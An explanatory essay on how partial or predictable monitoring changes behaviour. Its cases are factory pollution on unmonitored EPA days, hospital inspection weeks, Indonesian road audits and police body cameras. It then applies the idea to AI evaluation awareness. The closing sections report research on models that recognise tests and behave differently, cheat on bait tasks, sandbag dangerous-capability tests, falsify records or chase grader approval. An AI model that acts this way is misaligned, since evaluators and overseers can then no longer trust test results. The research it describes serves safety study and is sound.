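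The auditors working under the new rules reported more truthfully and falsely listed far fewer plants as compliant. Because the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Re-checking alone might have made reports much more truthful, or auditors might have kept protecting the plants that paid them and accepted being caught occasionally.

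The plants in the reformed group also reduced their emissions, although the experiment was designed to correct the auditors' reporting. The plants could no longer count on an auditor to record a false reading just below the legal limit.

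## Inspections that cover only some days or some parts of the work

Few organisations can review everything. If a bank supervisor reads loan files only on Fridays, the loan officer knows when to be careful. If he picks files at random all week, she knows only how likely he is to look. If he reads every file but checks only the credit report, she knows which parts of her work he won't check.

### Published and random checks

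Suppose a sawmill is required to stop its saws every afternoon to clean out the dust, which can catch fire. Skipping the cleaning saves the owner 100 a day. An inspector fines him 400 if she visits on a day he skipped it. He cares only about money, and he has to decide each day before he knows whether she is coming.

If she rolls a die every morning and visits only on a six, the expected penalty for skipping is 400/6, or about 67, which is less than 100, so he never cleans. If she visits on one day in three at random, the expected penalty is 133 and he cleans every day. His choice changes at 100/400, or one day in four. Below that rate, extra visits don't change what this owner does, although real owners have different costs and would not all change at the same rate.

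Now suppose she visits every sixth day and publishes the dates. He cleans only on those days. Her records show full compliance, while the true rate is 17%.

| Inspector's visits | Days when the mill cleans | Compliance in her records |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one day in six | 0% | 0% |
| Random, one day in three | 100% | 100% |
| Published, one day in six | 17% | 100% |
| Published, one day in three | 33% | 100% |
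| One surprise visit in each six-day week | 17% | 50% |

The last row shows that a surprise visit can still be partly predictable. On Monday the chance of a visit is one in six. If the inspector hasn't come before Thursday, the chance that day is one in three, and if she hasn't come before Saturday, a visit that day is certain. The owner therefore starts cleaning on Thursday if she hasn't come yet, and stops once she has. (On Wednesday the expected penalty is exactly 100, and the table assumes he skips cleaning.) She finds the mill clean on half her visits, although he cleans on only one day in six. She can avoid this by rolling a die every morning to decide whether to visit, because a visit today then doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow.

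When the budget covers inspections on only one day in six, publishing the dates gets more cleaning done than choosing them at random, but the records then don't show how much cleaning happens on ordinary days. Random inspections at this rate don't deter the person being inspected from skipping the cleaning, but they do give an accurate record of how often he skips it.

Random checks also make their effect harder to detect. If the mill owner can't tell inspection days from others, he behaves the same on both, even when the checks are his only reason for cleaning. To measure the observation gap, a researcher would have to compare his mill with one whose owner expects no visits.

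### Air quality on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has monitored air quality on a schedule close to the published one-in-six schedule. Under the Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles in the air below a national limit, and those that fail face costly restrictions on industry. Many monitors collect the particles on filters that a technician must retrieve. According to the agency's 1993 figures, running such a site every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for running it every day. The EPA published each year's monitoring dates in advance.

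Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare air pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five unmonitored days between them. Around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, he found 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days, which is about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends.

Very little else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the obvious explanation for the gap. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to create one. The gap did not appear near monitors that ran every day, or near more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit.

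The gap varied widely around the average. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when the level had been far below it. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. Their plants run at roughly 60% of capacity, so they can probably move work from one day to another more easily than a power station that runs around the clock.

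Local governments seem to have played a part. When they expect bad air, they issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to start a warning on a monitored day, which accounts for about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied. Warnings are useful on bad days, but their timing should depend on air quality rather than the monitoring schedule.

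For sites monitored every third day, Zou's estimate of the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. This result does not fit the sawmill example, in which an owner who knows the dates can skip the cleaning on all the remaining days, however many dates there are. Perhaps cutting production every third day disrupts a factory too much. Zou did find a response at sites on this schedule that were far from any daily monitor, so monitoring every third day may not prevent the response everywhere.

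The EPA Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern for 2014 to 2020. It estimates that pollution near sites that monitor every third day was 9% higher on unmonitored days, while its result for sites that monitor every sixth day was inconclusive. It also found that pollution near sites that monitor daily was about 4% higher when their monitors were off.

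These estimates are weaker evidence than Zou's. The inspectors did not control for season or weather, and they did not exclude wildfires. Their pollution data also came from a model that used readings from ground monitors as well as satellites, so the figures for monitored and unmonitored days may differ partly because of how the model was built. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the inspectors.

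The result for daily monitors suggests that local agencies, which run the monitors, could also avoid review by scheduling maintenance for days when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, proposed a test for this that uses governments' own pollution warnings to infer which days they expected to be bad. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a preliminary EPA analysis in which 79 of 1,343 particle-monitoring sites were missing more data on high-pollution days than on other days. The monitoring system as a whole showed no such pattern, and monitors can also fail without anyone intending it.

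In December 2024 the EPA stopped posting the schedule on its public website. Factories will find it harder to look up the dates, but the local agencies that run the monitors still need them. If those agencies help reduce pollution on monitored days, hiding the schedule from the public will only partly solve the problem.

### Surprise visits to hospitals and classrooms

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them every 18 to 36 months. The commission's *Unannounced Survey Process Fact Sheet* states that all its hospital inspections are unannounced. Once the inspectors arrive, however, the staff know they will be observed for about a week.

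In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. They used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 for Medicare patients, most of whom are elderly. Hospitals did not know the inspection date in advance, so they could not easily admit healthier patients that week, and the two groups were similar.

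Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). For the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks, that would mean roughly 290 fewer deaths, with an interval of about 25 to 540. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 percentage points.

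Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times to test whether chance could explain the fall in deaths. The real fall was larger than 99.5% of the changes that the shuffled dates produced. This suggests that inspections affected patient care and not just paperwork, since tidier paperwork alone wouldn't keep patients alive.

Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Patients stayed as long as usual, and the researchers found no significant change in infections with a common hospital bacterium, deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital, or two standard measures of patient safety. According to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, they said further analysis was needed to find which changes in behaviour lowered mortality. One of them, Anupam Jena, suggested that staff may have been more focused. The result needs repeating with other inspections, because the mechanism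 is unknown and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero.

The study measures the effect of inspectors who are visibly present. It cannot show whether the possibility of a surprise visit improves care in ordinary weeks, because hospitals faced that possibility every week before the inspectors came.

In Washington, DC, evaluators visited classrooms without notice and scored the lessons, and the scores affected teachers' pay and jobs. In *Enacting the Rubric* (2021), Aaron Phipps and Emily Wiseman used random variation in the timing of these visits to compare periods when a teacher was more or less likely to receive one. Teachers worked to improve their practice when a visit was more likely, so the prospect of a visit changed their teaching before the evaluator arrived.

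Unannounced visits thus don't necessarily produce steady effort. A teacher who knows she will get only one visit this term has less reason to prepare once it is over, like the sawmill owner after the inspector leaves. The classroom scores may then come disproportionately from lessons that teachers prepared for a visitor.

### Road audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested what happens when a small chance of review becomes a certainty. His field experiment covered 608 villages in Java, each about to use government money to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. After the villages had settled their budgets but before they started building, a random selection of them learned that their project was certain to be audited. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public village meeting.

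Olken measured corruption independently of the auditors. After construction, his engineers dug ten sample holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained. Other surveyors collected local prices and asked what workers had been paid. Villagers did not learn about the engineers' survey until the surveyors arrived, so it could not have affected how they built the road. Some sand and gravel is always lost during construction, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much loss was normal.

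The gap between what a village said it spent on its road and what the road seemed to have cost was about 28% in villages without the promised audit and 19% in villages with it. Across different ways of estimating the effect, Olken put the reduction at about eight percentage points. Officials had mostly been claiming for materials and labour that never went into the road, rather than exaggerating prices.

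The expectation of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. Some villages had an audit during construction and another afterwards, while others had only the later one, which took place after the engineers had finished measuring. The reduction did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money was missing. An inspection may not catch a violation. If the sawmill's inspector came every day but noticed only one skipped cleaning in five, the expected penalty would be 400/5, or 80, and skipping would still pay. The Indonesian auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts or faulty procedures, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. Audits appeared to work best where the village head faced an election within two years and had more to lose from a bad report.

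Officials also responded to audits by hiring more relatives. The auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who had been hired to build it. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. Overall, about 30% of the households surveyed had someone in paid work on the road.

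Officials may have hired relatives as a favour to their families, in place of theft, or because they trusted them to do good work when an audit was coming. Olken found some evidence for favouritism. Officials' relatives were more likely than similar villagers to get the better-paid jobs, and he found no comparable increase in hiring among people with many social ties, whom an official might equally expect to be reliable. He called this evidence suggestive, not definitive.

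In a separate part of the experiment, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials explained their spending. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the estimation method, but missing spending on materials hardly changed. Workers had a personal reason to ask about wages, whereas each person would gain only a little from a thicker layer of gravel. Because materials made up most of the cost, the invitations had no significant effect on total missing spending.

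### Tasks that nobody measures

Employers can often measure only some of the tasks in a job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that paying more for the measured tasks gives workers a reason to move time and attention away from the rest. Paying teachers for test scores, for example, may lead them to neglect their pupils' curiosity and clear speech, which the test does not cover. The employer may then do better with a fixed salary, even though it gives teachers no extra reason to raise scores.

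A simple version of the model shows what this depends on. A loan officer puts effort *a* into checking credit reports, which her supervisor reviews, and effort *b* into visiting applicants' businesses, which he does not. She gets a reward of *w* for each unit of checking, and each unit of visiting is worth *m* to her because she takes pride in it. Her satisfaction is

$$w\,a + m\,b - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 + k\,a\,b\right)$$

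The part in brackets is the cost of her effort. If *k* is positive, work on one task makes the other more tiring, and if *k* is negative it makes the other easier. Assuming that *k* lies between −1 and 1 and that she does some of both tasks, her best choice of visiting is

$$b = \frac{m - k\,w}{1-k^2}$$

A higher reward for checking therefore reduces visiting when *k* is positive and increases it when *k* is negative. In the table, *m* is 6 and the reward for checking rises from 6 to 9.

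| How the tasks affect each other | Checking: before, after | Visiting: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = 0.5) | 4, 8 | 4, 2 |
| They are independent (*k* = 0) | 6, 9 | 6, 6 |
| They help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 12, 16 | 12, 14 |

Reading credit reports and visiting businesses compete for a loan officer's time if her hours are fixed and each visit takes an afternoon. The tasks help each other if a close reading of the credit report shows her what to ask at the bakery, so that she learns more in a shorter visit. In that case, a supervisor who checks only her work on credit reports will also get better visits. He needs to know which situation he is in, but he can't tell from that work alone, because it improves whether the visits get better, get worse or stay the same.

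The argument also assumes that she was willingly doing some of the unmeasured work before the reviews began. If she made no visits then, the reviews could not reduce them.

Olken's results on hiring fit the case of competing tasks, because theft and favouritism are alternative ways for officials to profit. The hospital inspections show no sign of a similar drawback. Deaths fell during inspection weeks even though the inspectors, who look at many parts of a hospital's work, don't grade it on that week's deaths. Attention to what inspectors examine may have improved patient care generally, but this is a guess, because nobody knows what the staff changed.

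### Body cameras in Washington

Body cameras, which might seem to remove the problem of partial review by recording every encounter, made little difference on average to how often police officers in Washington, DC, used force or how many complaints they received. Researchers working with the police randomly assigned 2,224 officers to work with or without cameras, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock reported the results in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019).

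One possible explanation is that officers did not expect anyone to watch the footage. A camera records a whole shift, but a supervisor has time to watch only a tiny part of it. An officer who knows that hardly anyone views routine footage is in much the same position as the loan officer whose security camera recordings nobody checks. The trial compared officers with and without cameras but did not vary how often supervisors reviewed the footage, so it cannot test this explanation.

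Rare review of routine footage could explain why officers' everyday manners did not improve, but it is a less convincing explanation for serious uses of force. An officer may reasonably expect nobody to watch the recording of an ordinary traffic stop, but if he breaks someone's arm, he should expect an investigator to ask for the footage.

Officers without cameras may also have behaved as if they were being recorded, because they often worked alongside colleagues who had cameras. That would shrink the difference between the groups even if cameras improved everyone's conduct. Olken had worried about a similar problem, so he promised audits to either all or none of the study villages in each district subdivision.

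Bystanders could already film the police on their phones, so the camera may have changed officers' expectations little. The department had also spent years reforming its use of force, which may have left less to improve. Some decisions to use force happen too quickly for officers to think about a later review. Viewing the footage more often would probably do little to change those decisions, although it might still affect how officers approach people beforehand.

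The trial is good evidence that giving officers cameras is not enough to produce a large change in a department like Washington's. It does not show that reviewing the recordings would fail. A trial could isolate the effect of review by giving every officer a camera, randomly varying how much of the footage supervisors watch, and telling the officers in advance.

### Whether good behaviour outlasts the review

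Inspection does much less good when people drop the habits they formed under it, as they did in the pollution data. Zou identified 490 cases in which a monitor that ran every sixth day closed permanently. The national monitoring calendar continued, so he could still tell which days each monitor would have run. While the monitors operated, pollution at these sites averaged about 2.1% lower on monitored days than on other days. After they closed, pollution on the formerly monitored days rose to roughly the level of the others.

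Hospital deaths returned to their earlier level after the inspectors left, much as the effect of auditors on hand washing seemed to fade. A week may be too short to form a habit. Staff may also be unable to sustain some of the extra effort, if they postponed other work or tired themselves out.

The Washington teachers are a partial exception. Phipps and Wiseman found that they improved after successive evaluations, as well as when a visit was likely. The evaluators gave them feedback on their lessons, whereas factories get no advice on running more cleanly from an air monitor. Teachers may have kept what they learned, but they also knew that more visits would come, so the result does not show what would happen if the visits ended.

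Learning could make less frequent inspections sufficient even for someone who cares only about money. Suppose daily inspections force the sawmill owner to clean every day for a year, and his workers find a quicker method that lowers the cost of cleaning from 100 to 60 a day. Random visits on one day in six, with an expected penalty of 67 for each day he doesn't clean, are now enough to keep him cleaning. If the visits stop altogether, he saves 60 a day by not cleaning.

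## AI models that recognise a test

Factories near American air monitors knew on which days the air would be measured because the government published the dates. AI models get no such schedule, but a model may recognise a test from the material it receives. This is called *evaluation awareness*. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes it as the observer effect of alignment research, the field that studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend.

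Evaluation awareness already hinders safety reviews. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge the alignment of one leading model because its output so often included statements that it was being tested.

Most of this research concerns language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Many now work as *agents*, which carry out tasks by running commands and opening files. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers search this reasoning for remarks about being tested. Researchers who write that a model "guesses" or "believes" something are describing what it writes and does, and their results don't depend on whether it experiences anything.

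### The worry as an argument

Suppose the bank wants an AI agent to do the loan officer's job. It first gives the agent 1,000 invented applications, each with a warning that the applicant's medical records are off limits. The agent opens the records in 2% of cases, and the bank puts it to work expecting about the same. The common worry is that the agent recognised the invented applications as a test and will open the records more often when the applicants are real. As an argument, it runs:

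1. Models can tell tests from real use.
2. Telling them apart changes what they do.
3. The change makes them look better.
4. So tests understate how often models misbehave.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the agent takes its work for a test, and *m* the rate at which it misbehaves. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, then

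$$m_{\text{test}} - m_{\text{use}} = (q_{\text{test}} - q_{\text{use}})\,(m_{\text{thinks test}} - m_{\text{thinks real}})$$

The first premise makes the first bracket positive, the second makes the second bracket nonzero, and the third makes it negative. Suppose the agent recognises 70% of tests and mistakes 10% of real work for a test. If it opens the records 10% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 30% of the time otherwise, the bank will measure 16% in the test and get 28% in real use. But if it opens them 50% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and still 30% otherwise, the bank will measure 44% and get 32%, so the test makes the agent look worse than it is.

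The formula assumes that the test matches the real work, which it may not. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that sets up a company's security systems in a test, believes the task is real, and still acts differently in its actual job because the work there is different. A difference in behaviour between test and use is therefore not enough to show that the model recognised the test.

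### Can models tell tests from real use?

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the usual starting point on this subject. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and asked nine models which kind each one was. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. On transcripts of agents at work, it scored 0.95 and two human reviewers scored 0.996. Ordinary conversations were harder, with the best models scoring between 0.71 and 0.77 and the humans 0.81.

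These scores measure how well models can tell a test from real use when asked. A loan officer might never wonder whether a file is a dummy until a researcher raises the possibility, and some of the models treated the question as a sign of a test. The models also answered "test" too often, and a model that takes everything for a test will recognise every test but have no reason to behave differently in real use.

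Stronger evidence comes from models that mentioned being tested without being asked. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. The gap was therefore more than 33 percentage points for every model, so the first premise holds for these models. However, one model mistook nearly a quarter of the real situations for tests.

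*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI wrote that more capable models are better at spotting invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem to exist only to provoke a particular response. Newer models may therefore recognise tests that looked realistic to earlier ones.

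Part of the increase seems to come from training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers at OpenAI looked back at one stretch of this training for the company's o3 model. At the start, the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 2% of its attempts at such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6%, although the training had included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the figure stayed at zero.

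### Recognition that a model does not state

Counting remarks misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Heidari and colleagues therefore recorded the internal activity of six freely available models on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference within the pairs to build a *probe*, which measures how test-like any other prompt appears from the model's internal activity.

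The probe distinguished honesty-test questions from ordinary conversations in all six models, scoring above 0.7 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. But when another AI model read 3,000 answers from each of the six, it found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19, and for most models it was no higher than a randomly chosen direction in the internal activity would have given.

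Models may register more than they state, or the probe may respond partly to something else, such as the tidy style in which people write test questions. The 0.7 score also comes from the stage of each model's computation where the probe worked best, and at some stages the probe did no better than chance. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a model's failure to mention a test is little evidence that it didn't recognise one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise reports that most of the freely available models in its survey almost never mentioned a test, and warns that people who monitor only what models write will miss unstated awareness.

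Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that its Claude models may notice tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Guessing what the test is for

A loan officer who spots a dummy file knows that somebody will mark her work, but not what her supervisor is checking. How she behaves depends on what she thinks will earn a good mark. She will hurry if she thinks he wants to know how fast she works, and slow down if she thinks he has planted a forged bank statement.

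A model can likewise recognise a test and misjudge its purpose. OpenAI's researchers describe how a model might correctly recognise an alignment test, in which it should refuse a dangerous instruction, but conclude that the grader rewards obedience.

Models are fairly good at guessing a test's purpose when they get some help. When Needham and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that a transcript came from a test and offered possible purposes, it chose correctly 93% of the time. It was right 84% of the time when it wasn't told the transcript came from a test, and nearly half the time when it had to name the purpose in its own words.

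Models' guesses about what a test measures are associated with large differences in behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorts remarks by Qwen3-32B, a freely available Chinese model, into two kinds. In the first, the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and in the second, it wrote that the user was testing its limits. The model complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of remark. Averaging over both kinds would hide most of this difference. The comparison can't show that the remark caused the behaviour, though, because an innocent-sounding request might lead a model both to think of an ability test and to comply.

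A model may also suspect that it is being tested and behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic tries to distinguish awareness from its effect on behaviour in audits where one AI system examines a model's internal activity and another scores the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that the scoring system linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the resulting change in behaviour. Awareness could lead to a refusal, a more careful answer or a shortcut, so readers cannot tell from the higher percentage alone whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous.

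### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Researchers can test the second premise by changing a model's awareness of being tested and watching its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) summarises early results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Removing signs of awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding them reduced it. These results are the best evidence for the common worry because they support both the second and third premises.

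Many of these experiments use *steering*, in which researchers add something to a model's internal activity, or subtract something from it, while the model works. An adjustment that suppresses the model's awareness of a test might also reduce refusals directly, so a drop in refusals doesn't prove that awareness was affecting them. Similarly, cutting one cable can turn off both the lights and the fan in a room, even though the fan doesn't depend on the lights.

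Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found something like the observer effect in an AI model. Earlier work they cite, including a 2026 study by Joseph Bloom, had linked models' spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. To find out why, they identified 5,000 units in the model QwQ-32B whose activity was unusual while it was writing such remarks, and held those units at the level they had at other times. The remarks almost disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. Holding a similar number of randomly chosen units steady had little effect on the remarks.

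But refusals also fell in attempts where the model would not have mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues estimated that the remarks accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall. They then repeated the experiment while preserving the part of the units' output that pushes the model towards refusing. This restored about half of the lost refusals without restoring the remarks. The units apparently contribute to both the remarks and the refusals.

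The 4% to 10% estimate applies only to recognition that the model writes down, and unwritten recognition could matter more. The study also covers only refusals in one model of moderate size. Even so, it gives good reason not to assume that every steering experiment measures the effect of awareness.

A simpler approach is to tell the model that it is in a test. When Hsu and Arnesen did this, success on their safety test did not change significantly. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a large effect by adding one line to tasks that offered an opportunity to cheat. The line identified the tasks as part of a benchmark of how agents behave. With it, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

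The two results may conflict less than they appear to. A model told only that it is being tested has to guess what earns a good mark. A line about measuring behaviour strongly hints that someone is watching for cheating, and Fable 5.2 may have given that hint more weight than Fable 5.1 did. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, so this explanation needs a proper test. For now, the second premise is true of some models in some tests, and the effect seems to depend more on what a model thinks the test is about than on whether it notices the test.

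### Does the change make models look better?

In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, behaviour changed in the opposite direction to the one the third premise predicts. Their test measures whether an agent respects warnings and restrictions that it comes across in the middle of a long task. All six models respected them less often in the test than in comparable real situations, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test therefore overstated how often the models misbehaved in those situations.

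The models' beliefs about what was being tested may explain this. Across all test attempts, they succeeded 46.1% of the time. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. It succeeded only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page in the hope that an agent will obey them.

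The low figure makes sense because a model should ignore planted instructions. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted one will therefore ignore it, as it should in a test of whether it resists planted instructions. The bank's agent might open the medical records because it mistook the note forbidding this for an outsider's trick.

Hsu and Arnesen did not assign these guesses at random, so the wording of the warnings may explain both the wrong guesses and the failures. Some warnings may have been worded so oddly that they looked like an attack and were also easy to overlook. In a second experiment, the researchers told models the purpose of the test. Success rose substantially when the stated purpose was correct and fell substantially when it was wrong, so beliefs about the purpose can change behaviour. But like de Quidt and colleagues' participants, whom the experimenter asked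 for a favour, these models had a much stronger hint than models that have to guess. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the original gap came from guesses.

The comparison does not show that the whole gap comes from the models' beliefs about being tested, because the researchers could only roughly match test cases with real ones. If the test's designers chose harder or more tempting situations than programmers meet in a normal week, the models would have done worse in the test even if they had believed every case was real. The comparison also covered only six models.

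OpenAI noted that models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. The bank could use such a test to choose between two agents, though it could not tell from the scores how often the chosen one would open the medical records.

Another experiment produced a model that behaved worse when it knew about a grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly made tasks that rewarded cheating. In ordinary conversation the model refused to help with a terrorist plot, as the normal version does, but it helped when the prompt mentioned grading and it could see a grader in its surroundings. No company would release such a model, so the experiment is little evidence of how common the problem is. It does show that expecting to be graded can prompt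 bad behaviour in a model that was previously rewarded for it.

In two tests from OpenAI's history of o3, the model behaved worse when it wrote more about being graded, the opposite of what the third premise predicts. Both tests compare the model at the end of the training described earlier with the released model. In a test of whether the model falsifies records, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether the model deliberately does badly, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. However, safety training changed many other things between the two versions. OpenAI's researchers also point out that in the first test the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may only have stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

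Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across a set of tasks built to tempt it, while the next most honest model cheated in about 30%. peralice then tried Fable 5.2 on one task from another benchmark, and the model exploited flaws that nobody had planted as bait. One task is very little evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect from a model that recognises bait.

In tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, a model looks safer if it does badly. According to Kumari, Anthropic's risk report raises the possibility that a model might hold back in such a test to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. The test would then understate what the model can do, which is a different error from understating how often it misbehaves.

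### Two copies with opposite beliefs

If beliefs about the grader decide which way a model's behaviour shifts, researchers need a way to set those beliefs. OpenAI and Apollo Research tried this in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains the difficulty they faced, which is that whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing what its makers intend.

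The researchers therefore made the two come apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, began with a trivial matter of style. Programmers can write certain repeated steps either as a loop or in a compact form called a list comprehension. The researchers wrote fictional articles and textbooks in which graders reward comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, and trained one copy of a model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks. The *grader gap* is

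$$\text{rate of comprehensions in copy 1} - \text{rate of comprehensions in copy 2}$$

Invented figures show what it picks up.

| What the model follows | Copy 1: grader wants comprehensions, company wants loops | Copy 2: grader wants loops, company wants comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own habit | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| The grader | 90% | 30% | +60 points |
| The company | 30% | 90% | −60 points |

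With only one copy, the result would have had other plausible explanations. A model that starts writing comprehensions after reading that graders like them may have inferred that users like them too, or reading about comprehensions may simply have made it more likely to write them. Setting the grader's preferences against the company's in both copies makes these explanations much less likely. In other versions, the researchers replaced the company with the user or a fictional European law.

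The researchers applied the method to several stages of o3's training, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, but when they set two other authorities against each other, such as the company and the law, the gap stayed small. So the training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than more obedient in general.

Højmark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of programming style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the job by any means while the company demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The two copies behaved much alike early in training, but late in training, whether a copy kept its promise depended heavily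 on which version it had learned. A second test, on falsifying records, gave the same result.

Because the method is indirect, the researchers tested it on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or the company, and in short programming tasks the method correctly identified the favoured authority each time. They also measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The gap changed far less in a second model, whose tendency to exploit flaws was weaker.

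These results help explain why the evidence on the third premise is mixed. A model like late-stage o3 would look honest if it thought the test measured honesty, and dishonest if it thought the test measured whether it got things done. The fourth step of the argument therefore holds when a model correctly guesses a test's purpose, but can fail or reverse when it doesn't. The main limitation is that Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 from before its safety training, not the model that OpenAI released. Safety training might make a model's honesty depend less on the grader, or might only teach it that graders usually reward honesty, and an evaluator could not tell which from a good score on an honesty test.

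### How far the comparison with people goes

Feng and colleagues compare evaluation awareness to the Hawthorne effect and to demand characteristics. Demand characteristics are the closer match, because they also work through guesses about what a study is for. Tetlock's participants moved towards the views of the partner they expected, and Højmark and colleagues' copies moved towards whatever they had learned the grader preferred. The researchers assigned the beliefs in both experiments, so beliefs about an audience must have changed behaviour in people and in at least some models.

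It is less clear whether it also matters who the audience is. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) reports on 100 sessions in which four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI has consciousness. In some sessions the models were told that human researchers were monitoring the debate, and in others that an AI system was. Over the course of a debate, the variety of the models' vocabulary rose by about 25% under human monitoring and 22% under AI monitoring. It rose by 18% when people would read the debate but not evaluate it. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo conclude that human observers have the stronger effect. With only 20 sessions of each kind, a difference of 3 percentage points is weak evidence for that, and a more varied vocabulary has no obvious connection with safe behaviour.

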